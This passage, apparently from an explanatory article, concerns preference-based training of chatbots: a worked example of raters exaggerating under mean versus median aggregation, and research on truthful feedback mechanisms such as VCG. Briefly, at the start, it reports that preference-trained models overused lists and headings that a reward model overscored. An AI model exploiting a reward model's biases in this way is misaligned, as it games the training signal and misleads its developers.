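The chatbots had only one to two billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), far fewer than the best current systems. Some of the behaviour appears in bigger models. Three public models with seven or eight billion parameters also used more lists and headings, which the Qwen reward model scored too highly, after their developers trained them on preferences.

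### When the agents are people again

Reward models usually learn from human raters, who compare two answers and say which is better. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that raters may be inattentive, strategic or ideologically motivated, and treats collecting their opinions as a problem in mechanism design.

Suppose Ann, Ben and Carla rate how blunt a chatbot should be on a scale from 0 to 10, and the developer uses the average. They want 3, 4 and 8, so honest answers give 5. Carla can raise this to about 5.7 by saying 10. If the developer uses the middle answer instead, honest answers give 4, and Carla can't raise it by exaggerating. Ann and Ben can't gain by lying either, so telling the truth is a dominant strategy.

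Using the middle answer makes it pointless to lie, but it can leave people less satisfied overall. If each person's dissatisfaction is the square of the distance between the result and what they want, the total is 17 at the middle answer and 14 at the average of everyone's honest answers. The survey describes the same kind of trade-off in research on real training methods, where removing the incentive to lie can lower the quality of the final model.

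Raters can manipulate the usual training method. According to *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026), Kleine Buening and colleagues showed that a rater can steer the trained model by changing how often she picks each kind of answer.

Some proposed solutions come straight from the auction literature. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) applies the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rules to people who report which of two outcomes they prefer. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) considers a platform that collects ratings from many workers over a long period and weights some workers' ratings more heavily. The paper calls a system truthful if each worker gets more influence or pay by being honest than by misreporting. It also requires the platform's average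 loss from not knowing the workers' true preferences to shrink towards zero over time.

This is incentive compatibility in almost its original sense, with influence over a chatbot as a possible reward. Influence costs the platform no money, but it can motivate only workers who care how the chatbot turns out, so the platform has to pay the rest.
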